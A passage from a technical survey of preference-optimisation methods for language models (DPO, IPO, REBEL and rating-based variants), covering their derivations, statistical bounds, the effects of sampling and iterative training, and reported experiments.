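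The limit on the margins also helps explain why DPO corrects so few of the reference model's raw rankings. If training stops when no margin exceeds log 3, the odds between two responses have changed by a factor of at most 3^(1/β). For β = 0.1 this factor is about 59,000, which is too small to overturn the most lopsided rankings, though longer training raises the limit.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

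DPO often lowers the probability of the responses it is meant to promote. This can happen because halving both probabilities in a pair leaves the loss unchanged.

The gradient shows when it happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l. To first order, the gap between the log-probabilities changes in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The winner's own log-probability, however, changes in proportion to

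‖g_w‖² − g_wᵀg_l.

A gradient step lowers the winner's log-probability if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's gradient is sufficiently longer. Take g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 0.5). A step of size 0.1 lowers the winner's log-probability by 0.10 and the loser's by 0.225, so the winner becomes about 10% less likely and the loser about 20% less likely. The loss on the pair still falls. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-Based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect gradient entanglement.

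This effect cannot occur with a single prompt and two one-token responses, because raising the preferred token's output score and lowering the other's by the same amount always makes the preferred token more likely. It requires interference between examples or between the tokens of longer responses. Im and Li's equations cover interference between examples. If a response is preferred in some comparisons and rejected in others, and the prompts have similar embeddings, its probability moves in the same direction in both sets of comparisons.

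Suppose that, for nearly identical prompts, the data contain 20 pairs in which A beats B and 30 in which C beats A. At the start, all three responses are equally likely and every pair has the same weight. The pairs push A's output score up 20 times and down 30 times, B's down 20 times, and C's up 30 times. A step that changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 lowers the loss on all 50 pairs, but it also lowers the probability of A from 33% to 29%, although A was the preferred response in 20 pairs.

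In this example the fall in A's likelihood is desirable, because C is better and should gain probability from A. The exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective also lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z(x), which can include a response that was preferred only to a poor alternative. A fall in likelihood is harmful when the probability moves to responses that annotators would have rejected.

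Razin, Malladi and colleagues documented such a case in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the training pairs contained two refusals. Training lowered the probability of both, and part of that probability went to harmful answers. The effect was strongest for pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented it.

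## Squared loss with a fixed target: IPO

The logistic loss keeps falling slightly as the preferred response's margin grows, so the size of DPO's margins depends partly on when training stops. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a fixed target for the log-ratio difference h and penalises h for being either too large or too small. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* as a way to learn directly from preference probabilities, without first translating them into rewards.

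### From a win rate to a squared loss

The derivation starts from a comparison policy μ, which in practice is the model that wrote the responses in the data set. Fix a prompt, and let g(y) be the probability that response y beats a random response from μ:

g(y) = E[ p(y≻y′) ], with y′ sampled from μ.

IPO looks for the policy that maximises

E[ g(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y sampled from π.

This is the RLHF objective with the win rate g in place of a reward, so the solution has the same form as before: π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β). For two responses, the normalising constant cancels and leaves

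h*(y,y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / β.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so h* can never exceed 1/β. A difference in Bradley–Terry rewards has no such limit.

Azar and colleagues place both methods in one family, which maximises the average of Ψ(p(y≻y′)) for some non-decreasing function Ψ. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives RLHF and DPO. The identity Ψ(q) = q gives IPO, hence the name. The log-odds put great weight on near-certain wins. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. Under IPO, the same increases add 0.009 and 0.1.

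If the win rates were known, one could find π* by drawing pairs from μ and regressing h on (g(y) − g(y′))/β. But the data set contains only a binary label I for each pair, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won. Azar and colleagues prove that regressing h on I/β has the same minimiser. This is surprising because the average label on a pair is p(y≻y′), which generally differs from g(y) − g(y′).

The proof uses the fact that h splits into one part for each response. Write s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h = s(y) − s(y′). Expanding either square gives h², a cross-term and a term that does not involve π, so it is enough to compare the cross-terms. With raw labels,

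E[ h·I ] = E[ s(y)g(y) ] − E[ s(y′)(1 − g(y′)) ] = E[ s(y)(2g(y) − 1) ].

With win rates,

E[ h·(g(y) − g(y′)) ] = 2E[ s(y)g(y) ] − 2E[ s(y) ]·E[ g(y) ] = E[ s(y)(2g(y) − 1) ].

The last step holds because the average win rate of responses from μ against μ is 1/2.

Each labelled pair enters the empirical loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. If h is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the two terms average to

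½[ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

(1/n) Σ ( h_i − 1/(2β) )².

This argument does not use a reward, so IPO needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, and the derivation holds even for cyclic preferences. It does require that exactly one response wins each comparison and that both responses are independent draws from μ. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or the best of several samples with the worst, violates the second condition. The minimiser is then still a compromise between the pairwise preferences, but it need not maximise the win rate against any particular policy.

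### An 80% preference and three labels

Suppose there are two responses, 80% of annotators prefer the first, and β = 0.1. For two responses, the population minimisers are

h = (2p − 1)/(2β) for IPO and h = log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO,

which gives 3 and about 13.9. If the reference policy finds both responses equally likely, the IPO policy chooses the better one with odds of 20 to 1 and the DPO policy with odds of about a million to 1. So the same β means a much weaker restraint in DPO, which would need β = 0.46 to reach h = 3. Comparisons of the two methods at equal β are therefore hard to interpret.

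Now suppose the data contain only three labels on this pair.

| Labels for the better response | Probability | h under IPO | h under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 5 | no finite minimiser |
| 2 | 38.4% | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 9.6% | −1.7 | −6.9 |
| 0 | 0.8% | −5 | no finite minimiser |

When the labels are unanimous, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, and the exact solution gives the losing response zero probability. Raising β doesn't prevent this, because it only rescales h, which still goes to infinity. IPO's estimate stays finite and averages exactly 3 over the four outcomes, since it is linear in the share of labels. It is still very noisy, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

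Most pairs in real data have a single label, so unanimity is the normal case. DPO then has no finite minimiser if the model class can rank every training pair correctly by arbitrarily large margins, as a flexible network often can. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older RLHF pipeline suffers less from this problem because its reward models are underfitted, which keeps the rewards finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also argues that DPO loses a source of regularisation when it drops the separate reward model.

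DPO's gradient weight on a pair shrinks towards zero as the pair's lead h grows, but it never changes sign. IPO's weight is proportional to 1/(2β) − h, so once h exceeds the target of 1/(2β), gradient descent on that pair reduces h.

However, this restraint applies only to the ratio between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* criticises IPO for not controlling how far each response individually moves from the reference. Preferred responses can therefore become less likely under IPO, as they can under DPO.

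The fixed target also limits how many of the reference model's raw rankings IPO can reverse. Chen and colleagues show that even at zero loss, a pair stays misranked by raw likelihood if the reference log-odds against the preferred response exceed 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, that threshold corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. Overcoming odds of 10^15 to 1, as in the earlier example with 50 extra tokens, would require β below 0.015.

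### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on bandit problems with no prompt and only three or four possible responses. For the three-response problems, they trained one output score per response for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

One data set contained three labels: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO moved all probability to A at every value of β tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. The exact IPO solution puts a gap of 1/(3β) between the log-probabilities of neighbouring responses, so A, B and C get 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and A gets 96% at β = 0.1.

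In another experiment, Azar and colleagues considered a response, C, that never wins. They report that DPO drives its probability to zero whatever the value of β, whereas IPO lowers it only gradually as β falls. They consider this case more common in practice, because most responses in a large space appear once or not at all. However, the data set printed in the paper doesn't fit the result, because it contains only A over B and B over A, and on those labels neither loss depends on the probability of C. The DPO effect occurs on any data set in which C appears and always loses.

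In the last problem, which had four responses, D beats each of the others 75% of the time, A beats B 99% of the time, and A, B and C form a cycle. At β = 0.1, Azar and colleagues report that IPO favours D and DPO favours A, and they attribute the DPO result to the 99% preference. A direct calculation confirms the IPO result. Against a uniform μ, D has a win rate of 0.69 and A has 0.50, so the IPO policy gives D a probability of 78%. The DPO result is harder to explain, because when all pairs are equally common, the DPO minimiser orders responses by total wins, which also puts D first. A could come first only if some pairs were more common than others, or because of some other detail of the experiment.

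These problems illustrate the role of β clearly, but they are tiny. Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to future work.

### Does one target suit every pair?

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target, βh = 1/2, for every pair. It argues that this target is too high when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, so IPO exaggerates their difference, and too low when one is obviously better.

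At the minimum of the population loss, IPO separates close pairs less than DPO does. IPO sets a target for each label, and labels on the same comparison can disagree. If 51% of annotators prefer one response, their labels set a target of 1/(2β) for h, and the other 49% set a target of −1/(2β). The loss is minimised at the weighted average of these targets, where βh = 0.01. DPO's minimiser for the same pair is βh = 0.04. Flipped labels shrink h through the same averaging.

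The objection is correct that IPO barely separates clear pairs. Preferences of 95% and 99.9% give βh of 0.45 and 0.499 under IPO, compared with 2.9 and 6.9 under DPO. This matters little if the goal is a high win rate, because a response that already wins 95% of its comparisons has little left to gain. But if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the goal is a high reward, IPO discards a large difference in reward.

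The reply about close pairs also depends on averaging across labels. With one label per pair, opposing labels can only come from similar pairs, through the model's shared weights. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately would bring every h to 5 at β = 0.1, whether the true preference was 51% or 99%, and the objection would then hold in full.

### Least squares and the d/n rate

For log-linear policies, h is linear in the weights, so minimising the IPO loss is ordinary least squares and has a closed-form solution. This makes the statistical analysis much simpler than for the logistic loss.

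Put each pair in a fixed order, so that its regression target is +1/(2β) or −1/(2β) depending on the label. The target has mean (2p − 1)/(2β) and variance p(1 − p)/β², which is at most 1/(4β²). Assume that the mean is linear in d features and that the labels are independent. A least-squares fit with d weights picks up the noise in only d of the n directions in which the data can vary, which gives the textbook bound

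E[ (1/n) Σ (ĥ_i − h*_i)² ] ≤ d/(4β²n).

With d = 100, n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the root-mean-square error in h is at most 0.5. The implied preference probability is 1/2 + βh, so its root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. Unlike the maximum-likelihood bound, this bound has no factor that grows exponentially with the score range, because IPO never converts probabilities into rewards. But the bound assumes that the probabilities are linear in the features, which generally contradicts the assumption of linear rewards.

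A similar rate holds for new pairs, and it doesn't require the linear model to be correct. Suppose the possible functions h form a convex class, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member, and never exceed H in size. Let h̄ be the best function in the class. The curvature of the squared loss then implies

R(h) − R(h̄) ≥ E[ (h − h̄)² ].

On any single pair, the losses of h and h̄ differ by at most 2(H + 1/(2β))·|h − h̄|. The variance of this difference is therefore at most V = 4(H + 1/(2β))² times the excess risk. When the excess risk is small, so is the variance, and sampling noise rarely makes h look much better than it is. A function with excess risk e can have a lower average loss than h̄ on the sample only if e is at most of order √(V·e·d/n), and hence of order V·d/n, up to logarithmic factors. A general Lipschitz loss lacks this link between variance and excess risk,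 which is why the usual rate is only √(d/n).

The argument can fail without convexity. Suppose there is one pair, β = 0.1, and the class has only two members, h = 5 and h = −5. With p = 0.505 and 10,000 labels, the majority favours the wrong response about 16% of the time. The wrong choice has an excess risk of 1, so the expected excess risk is about 0.16. In the worst case over p, the expected excess risk shrinks only like n^(−1/2). If the class instead contains every value between −5 and 5, the expected excess risk for the same p and number of labels is 0.0025.

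Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, since the average of two networks usually needs a larger network. The fast rate can still hold if the network can represent the ideal h exactly, but the number of weights is then a problem, because d/n is above 100,000 with 8 billion weights and 60,000 pairs. The effective dimension of a fine-tuned model may be much smaller, but this would have to be proved before a guarantee could rely on it. Log-ratios are also not naturally bounded. A 500-token response has a log-ratio of about 5 if each token becomes 1% more likely.

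### Bounds for modified versions of IPO

There appears to be no published finite-sample bound for unmodified IPO on a neural language model with one label per pair. The closest results are for either a modified algorithm or a different target solution.

In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) propose PD-IPO, an algorithm that maximises the win rate on one criterion, such as helpfulness, while keeping the win rate on a cost criterion, such as harmfulness, below a limit. For every response to every prompt, it draws N opponents from the reference policy, collects a label against each, and averages the labels to estimate g(y). It then regresses h on the differences between these estimates instead of on single labels. Another stage estimates the cost win rates in the same way and repeatedly adjusts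 the penalty on cost.

The theorem covers finite sets of prompts and responses, with policies that can take any form as long as they give positive probability to the same responses as the reference. It also assumes that some policy satisfies the cost limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition, and that the algorithm knows a constant ρ related to that room. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error from estimating the helpfulness win rates adds at most a term of order

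√( log(|X||Y|/δ)/N )

to the policy suboptimality, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of prompts and responses. The cost constraint adds further terms, some of which contain the largest ratio of policy to reference probability. The theorem caps this ratio at exp((1 + 2ρ)/β), which is about 10^13 for ρ = 1 and β = 0.1.

Without the constraint, a short argument is enough. If every estimated win rate is within t of the truth, every policy's estimated objective is also within t of its true value, so the policy with the highest estimate falls short of the true best by at most 2t. The simulations of Wei and colleagues have 30 prompts with 10 responses each. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 300 win rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,900 labels per response, or about 560,000 in total. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of responses, but N counts labels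 per response, so the total number of labels needed grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of responses.

To apply the method to language models, Wei and colleagues sampled a set of responses for each prompt and repeatedly compared responses within that set. With Llama3-8B, PD-IPO scored higher on helpfulness and harmlessness than all the DPO-based methods they tested. The theorem does not cover these runs, and Wei and colleagues leave the non-convexity of neural networks to future work.

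*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed comparison policy with the policy being trained, so the solution is the equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. It also replaces the average win rate with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and assumes a preference model that can estimate the preference probability for any pair.

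Their stability theorem assumes that replacing one training sample changes the risk-adjusted win rates by at most ζ. The equilibrium policy's IPO-type loss on new data then differs, on average, from its loss on the training data by at most a term of order √|Y|·ζ/c. Here c equals β for ordinary averages and β minus a correction for other risk measures, and it must stay positive. For regularised convex problems, ζ can shrink like 1/n, but Horwitz and colleagues note that preference models built on deep networks typically achieve only n^(−1/2). Also, √|Y| is enormous if Y contains all possible texts.

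Another theorem bounds the KL divergence between the true equilibrium and the one estimated from n preference samples by a term of order

M² log(|Y|/δ)/(c²n),

where M depends on the risk measure and is 1 for ordinary averages. This is a fast rate, although 1/c² multiplies the bound by 100 at β = 0.1. The logarithmic dependence on |Y| requires each sample to carry information about many responses at once. Single labels can't provide this for unrelated responses, since n labels involve at most 2n of them.

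Horwitz and colleagues also fine-tuned language models with these losses. On the hardest eighth of 100 random prompts, their best risk-adjusted IPO model was both preferred and safer in 37.1% of comparisons, against 27.1% for ordinary IPO. The reported spreads are 9.5 and 12.3 points, so the two ranges overlap and the evidence of an advantage is weak.

### How the sampled responses change the optimum

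IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but its optimal policy generally depends on the distribution μ that responses are sampled from, even with unlimited labels, because the win rate g(y) is an average over opponents from μ. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the population optimum of DPO does not depend on μ, as long as every response has a nonzero probability of being sampled.

The dependence is most extreme for responses that μ never produces. Azar and colleagues prove that the population loss has a unique minimiser if μ and the reference policy cover the same responses. If the data contain only A and B, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not constrain the probability of a third response C, so a policy that chooses C 99% of the time can be optimal. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar example to prove a negative result for IPO under partial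 coverage. The paper gives h = p/β for the covered pair instead of (2p − 1)/(2β), but the argument works with either value.

Even with full coverage, sampling can decide which response comes first. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, while B beats C 95% of the time. Then

g(A) − g(B) = 0.05·(μ_A + μ_B) − 0.40·μ_C,

where μ_A is the share of A among the sampled responses, and likewise for B and C. A therefore ranks above B only if C makes up less than one ninth of the samples. With equal shares, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO chooses B 71% of the time and A 26%, although annotators prefer A to either alternative. If the shares of A, B and C are 45%, 50% and 5%, A gets 55% and B gets 42%.

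*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed μ avoids such reversals for all preference patterns. If one response beats every other, some μ puts it first, but choosing that μ requires knowing the preferences. For some consistent orderings of the responses, no full-coverage μ reproduces the whole order. No μ reverses the order if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, meaning that when A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model has this property.

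Sampling still affects the size of the gaps in that case. Let A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −5. A beats B 73% of the time, and both almost always beat C. If 90% of the samples are C, the win rates of A and B are nearly equal, and at β = 0.1 IPO favours A over B by odds of 1.3 to 1. If only 10% are C, the odds are 8 to 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of this under a condition met by data with a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones. Shifting the samples towards better responses then always widens the gaps between the good ones, which makes the policy less diverse.

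### Training repeatedly on the model's own outputs

Developers often run several rounds of preference training, sampling new pairs from the latest model each time. The model then influences its own comparison policy. In some pipelines the latest model also replaces the reference policy, so the KL penalty no longer keeps it close to the original model.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes this process with two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and α. A share λ of sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed base policy. Each round solves the IPO problem exactly, so the results contain no sampling error.

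Two responses with the 80% preference from before illustrate the effect of α. One round at β = 0.1 adds 3 to the log-ratio difference, whatever μ is. With a fixed reference (α = 0), every round ends at h = 3. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference (α = 1), h goes from 3 to 6 to 9, and the odds between the responses grow from 20 to 1 after the first round to about 8,100 to 1 after the third. For α between 0 and 1, h approaches 3/(1 − α), which is 30 for α = 0.9.

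The paper proves that the same thing happens with more responses whenever preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking and some technical conditions hold. At α = 1, the policy ends up always choosing the top response. When α is below 1, the final policy keeps some diversity but becomes more concentrated as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

If preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep oscillating instead. For three responses that each beat the next with probability 1/2 + a, the uniform policy is unstable when

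α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With 80% preferences (a = 0.3), β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, this happens once more than 58% of the samples come from the current policy. In the same example, a separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point when λ is below about 0.38. Both results are reasons to keep some data from a fixed source, anchor the reference policy to a fixed model, and use a larger β. The paper finds similar behaviour for DPO.

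It also simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a data set of human quality ratings. Larger values of α or λ/β made the policy oscillate more on 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences, and reduced its diversity, often to almost nothing, on 4,924 consistently ordered sets. The simulation computed each policy from a formula, without training a language model. It compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or coherence, so the number of cyclic sets is not an estimate of how often real annotators' preferences form cycles.

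## Squared loss on measured reward differences: REBEL

IPO pulls the log-ratio difference h towards the same target for every labelled pair. A developer who has a numerical score for each response can instead set a larger target when one response is much better than the other. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) built an iterative algorithm on this idea in *REBEL*, short for "regression to relative reward based RL".

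REBEL needs a scorer, a function r(x,y) that returns a number for any response. The scorer is usually a reward model fitted to preference pairs, and human labels are used only in that fitting. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that such a scorer is a noisy proxy for the annotators' own reward. The theorems below concern the scorer's reward, so the reward model's error is additional to the error they bound.

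### One round of the algorithm

Let π_t be the policy at the start of round t. Each round has four steps.

1. Draw n prompts. For each prompt, sample one response y from π_t and another, y′, from a comparison distribution μ, which can be π_t itself or a fixed source.
2. Score both responses.
3. Find the policy π that minimises (1/n) Σ ( βh_t − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )², where h_t is the log-ratio difference with π_t as the reference policy.
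4. Use the result as π_{t+1} and start the next round.

Gao and colleagues write 1/η for β. The loss comes from the KL-regularised problem behind DPO, with π_t in place of the original reference. As in DPO, the normalising term β log Z(x), now computed with π_t, is the same for both responses and cancels in the reward difference. This leaves βh_t = r(x,y) − r(x,y′). A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair of responses solves the round's problem exactly.

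Another approach uses single responses and estimates the normalising term, β log Z(x), which can introduce a bias that pairing avoids. The loss used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models subtracts the average reward of sampled responses to the same prompt. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average biases the result because it is generally lower than β log Z(x). If 10% of responses earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0 and β = 1, the average is 0.10 but log Z(x) is 0.16.

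Differencing also removes any part of the score that depends only on the prompt, such as low marks for every answer to a hard question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares regression on score differences with regression on individual scores. If the model class cannot represent the prompt-only part, the bound for individual scores contains an error that more data does not remove and that is absent from the bound for differences. If the class can represent the scores well, differencing may only add variance, so neither method is always better.

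Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.5 and β = 1. One exact round raises the log-odds of the better response to 0.5 and its probability to 62%. Ten exact rounds raise the log-odds to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. In general, T exact rounds have the same effect as one exact round with β/T in place of β. Several small rounds are useful because the regression is never exact, and a small step keeps the policy close to the responses used to fit it.

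### Relation to natural policy gradient

An ordinary policy gradient follows the direction that raises expected reward fastest for a given change in the weights. Natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, follows the direction that raises it fastest for a given change in the policy's output distribution. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, the average of ggᵀ, where g = ∇log π_t(y|x). F describes how quickly the KL divergence between the old and new policies grows as the weights change.

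Gao and colleagues derive the connection by replacing log π with its first-order approximation around the current weights. Then h_t is linear in the weight change δ, and REBEL's regression becomes ordinary least squares. Its population solution is

δ = (1/β) F⁻¹ E[ g·( r(x,y) − r̄(x) ) ],

where r̄(x) is the average reward of π_t on the prompt, and both F and the expectation use an equal mixture of π_t and μ. (If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.) This is a natural policy gradient step with learning rate 1/β. For log-linear policies h_t is already linear, so the two algorithms coincide. For a large network F would be far too big to store, and REBEL avoids it by minimising the squared loss with an ordinary optimiser.

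### The bound over T rounds

The main theorem assumes that in every round the expected squared error of the regression is at most ε on fresh pairs, with one response from π_t and the other from μ. Let C be the largest ratio π⋆(y|x)/μ(y|x) for a comparison policy π⋆. With the constants from the proof, the policy suboptimality averaged over the T rounds is at most

2A √( log|Y| / T ) + √( 10Cε ).

Here |Y| is the number of possible responses, and A is the largest absolute value of the fitted reward after subtracting its average under π_t. At least one of the T policies performs at least as well as the average of all T.

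The first term comes from tracking the KL divergence of π⋆ from the current policy. Each round is an exact step for the fitted reward, and it reduces this divergence whenever π⋆ beats the current policy by enough on that reward. The divergence starts at K and cannot fall below zero, so π⋆ cannot beat the current policy by a large margin for many rounds. The best choice of β, A√(T/K), makes the first term 2A√(K/T).

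Gao and colleagues assume a uniform starting policy, for which K is at most log|Y|. A pretrained model is usually much closer to π⋆. For 53-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000, log|Y| is 573, whereas the policies in their summarisation experiments ended with KL divergences of about 30 from the starting model.

The second term accounts for the error from replacing the fitted reward with the scorer's reward. The regression is accurate on responses from π_t and μ, but the comparison requires accuracy on responses from π⋆, so the coverage factor C enters the bound. The proof also requires responses from π_t, because each reward is measured relative to its average under the current policy.

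The constant 10 is unnecessary. The squared error on a pair is the sum of the variance of the fitting error under π_t, its variance under μ, and the squared gap between the two mean errors. The argument needs only the last two parts, so the second term can be √(Cε).

When μ is π_t, as in most of the experiments, C changes every round, and the theorem does not bound its growth. Huang and colleagues address this case. Let C₀ be the reciprocal of the starting policy's probability of giving a best response, averaged over prompts. If the regression error stays below a certain tolerance, the last policy's suboptimality is at most β log(2C₀)/T, and on most prompts every policy gives a best response at least half as often as the starting policy did. The tolerance is strict. For C₀ = 10, β = 1 and a target of 0.1, their theorem needs 30 rounds with a mean squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ in each, even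 if no single error exceeds 1.

### Dividing a budget between rounds and samples

The regression error ε depends on the number of samples per round, a dependence that *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) writes explicitly into REBEL's error condition. Lee and colleagues give a bound with constants for finite model classes. Suppose the class has M functions with values between −1 and 1, the scores lie in the same range and contain no noise, and both responses come from the same policy. Their bound then implies, with probability 1 − δ,

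ε ≤ 59 log(2M/δ)/n.

For a million functions, 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this gives 0.010. As with IPO, the rate is 1/n instead of 1/√n because of the curvature of the squared loss. The bound requires the class to contain a function that differs from the scorer by at most a term that depends only on the prompt.

Gao and colleagues give an error of order d/n for log-linear policies and linear rewards. If each score carries independent noise with standard deviation s, a score difference has variance 2s², so ε is about 2s²d/n. Without noise, d pairs with linearly independent feature differences determine the reward exactly, so the error is zero.

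Now take a budget of N = nT scored pairs. With ε = 2s²dT/N, the bound becomes

2A√(K/T) + √( 2Cs²dT/N ).

More rounds reduce the first term but leave fewer pairs for each regression, which increases the second. The table uses A = 1, K = 4, C = 100, d = 50, s = 0.25 and a million pairs.

| Rounds (T) | Pairs per round (n) | Optimisation term | Regression term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62,500 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
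| 160 | 6,250 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1,600 | 625 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

At the best split, the bound falls only like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 million pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.63 is not very informative. The best split also depends on the noise. If the scorer is deterministic and the policy class can fit it, the regression term is much smaller and more rounds are worthwhile. If the class cannot fit the scorer, part of ε remains however large n becomes.

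### Experiments with REBEL

Gao and colleagues first trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size as the policy. GPT-4 compared 600 of the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the table gives the percentage that the model won. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard reinforcement-learning method at the time and trains an additional network to predict rewards.

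| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO on a fixed data set | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not tested |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it also sampled fresh pairs and scored them with the same reward model, but kept only the sign of each score difference. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points over it therefore suggests that the size of the score difference is useful. At 6.9B parameters, REBEL and PPO are effectively tied, and the PPO figure comes from another paper.

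For general chat, Gao and colleagues trained OpenChat-3.5 with REBEL and compared it with a model trained with APA, an earlier squared-loss method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, REBEL had a length-corrected win rate of 17.3%, against 14.7% for APA. Without the correction, APA led by 14.2% to 12.8%.

Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five sampled responses per prompt. After one round, REBEL's length-corrected win rate was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same pairs. A second round raised REBEL's win rate to 50.0%, but its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 to 30.4. They suspect the model overfitted to the prompts.

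The theorem does not describe the Llama runs well. In the first round β was 10⁻⁶, so a score difference of 0.01 gave h a target of 10,000. Even at h = 100, the fitted difference βh would be 1% of its target. Training in that round therefore did not come close to solving the regression. Instead, it raised h on every pair, with a weight roughly proportional to the score difference.

### How much more a rating tells than a label

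A binary label shows which response won, while a pair of ratings also shows by how much. If the rating difference equals the true reward difference plus Gaussian noise of variance V, it carries Fisher information 1/V about that difference. A Bradley–Terry label carries p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. With V = 1, one rating difference carries as much information as 4 labels when the responses are equally good, 9.5 labels when their rewards differ by 2, and 150 labels when they differ by 5. For equally good responses, a rating difference carries less information than a label once V exceeds 4.

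Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use both kinds of feedback. Let g be the winner's rating minus the loser's. Their ML-RDPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(βh) + (g − βh)²/(2V).

The first part is the DPO loss, and the second is REBEL's squared loss with a fixed reference policy. If the rating noise is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of the label, their sum is the joint negative log-likelihood of the two observations, up to a constant.

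With N pairs and a finite policy class Π, the policy suboptimality in the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

√( C_max · min{ R²e^R, R² + V } · log(|Π|/δ)/N ),

up to logarithmic factors. R is the largest reward, and C_max measures coverage of every policy in the class. Good ratings thus remove the exponential factor that affects guarantees based on labels alone. For R = 5 and V = 1, the smaller factor is 26 instead of about 3,700, so the bound needs about 140 times fewer pairs. If V is very large, the minimum falls back on the labels.

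This protection covers random noise but not systematic mistakes, such as a rater that always favours long answers. A second method, RDPO, makes no assumption about the distribution of rating errors. Its loss is

−log σ( βh − (β/β₁)g ),

so the rating difference acts as a margin, and a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. Apart from the coverage factor, the squared bound is proportional to the smaller of two errors: the error of DPO without ratings, and the mean squared error of the rating differences. Inaccurate ratings therefore need not make RDPO worse than DPO, but the theorem sets β₁ from the ratings' error, which a developer would have to know or estimate.

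In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the two responses in 10% or 30% of the training pairs. Performance worsened quickly at β₁ = 1/40 but barely changed at β₁ = 1/10. With uncorrupted ratings, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six combinations of base model and benchmark, and ML-RDPO in two. ML-RDPO also beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

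These tests used a version of UltraFeedback. Lee and colleagues note that its preference pairs come from numerical GPT-4 ratings. The ratings therefore largely determine the label, which contradicts ML-RDPO's independence assumption. The results support using the size of the rating difference, but they do not test combining two independent sources.

### How fresh samples improve coverage

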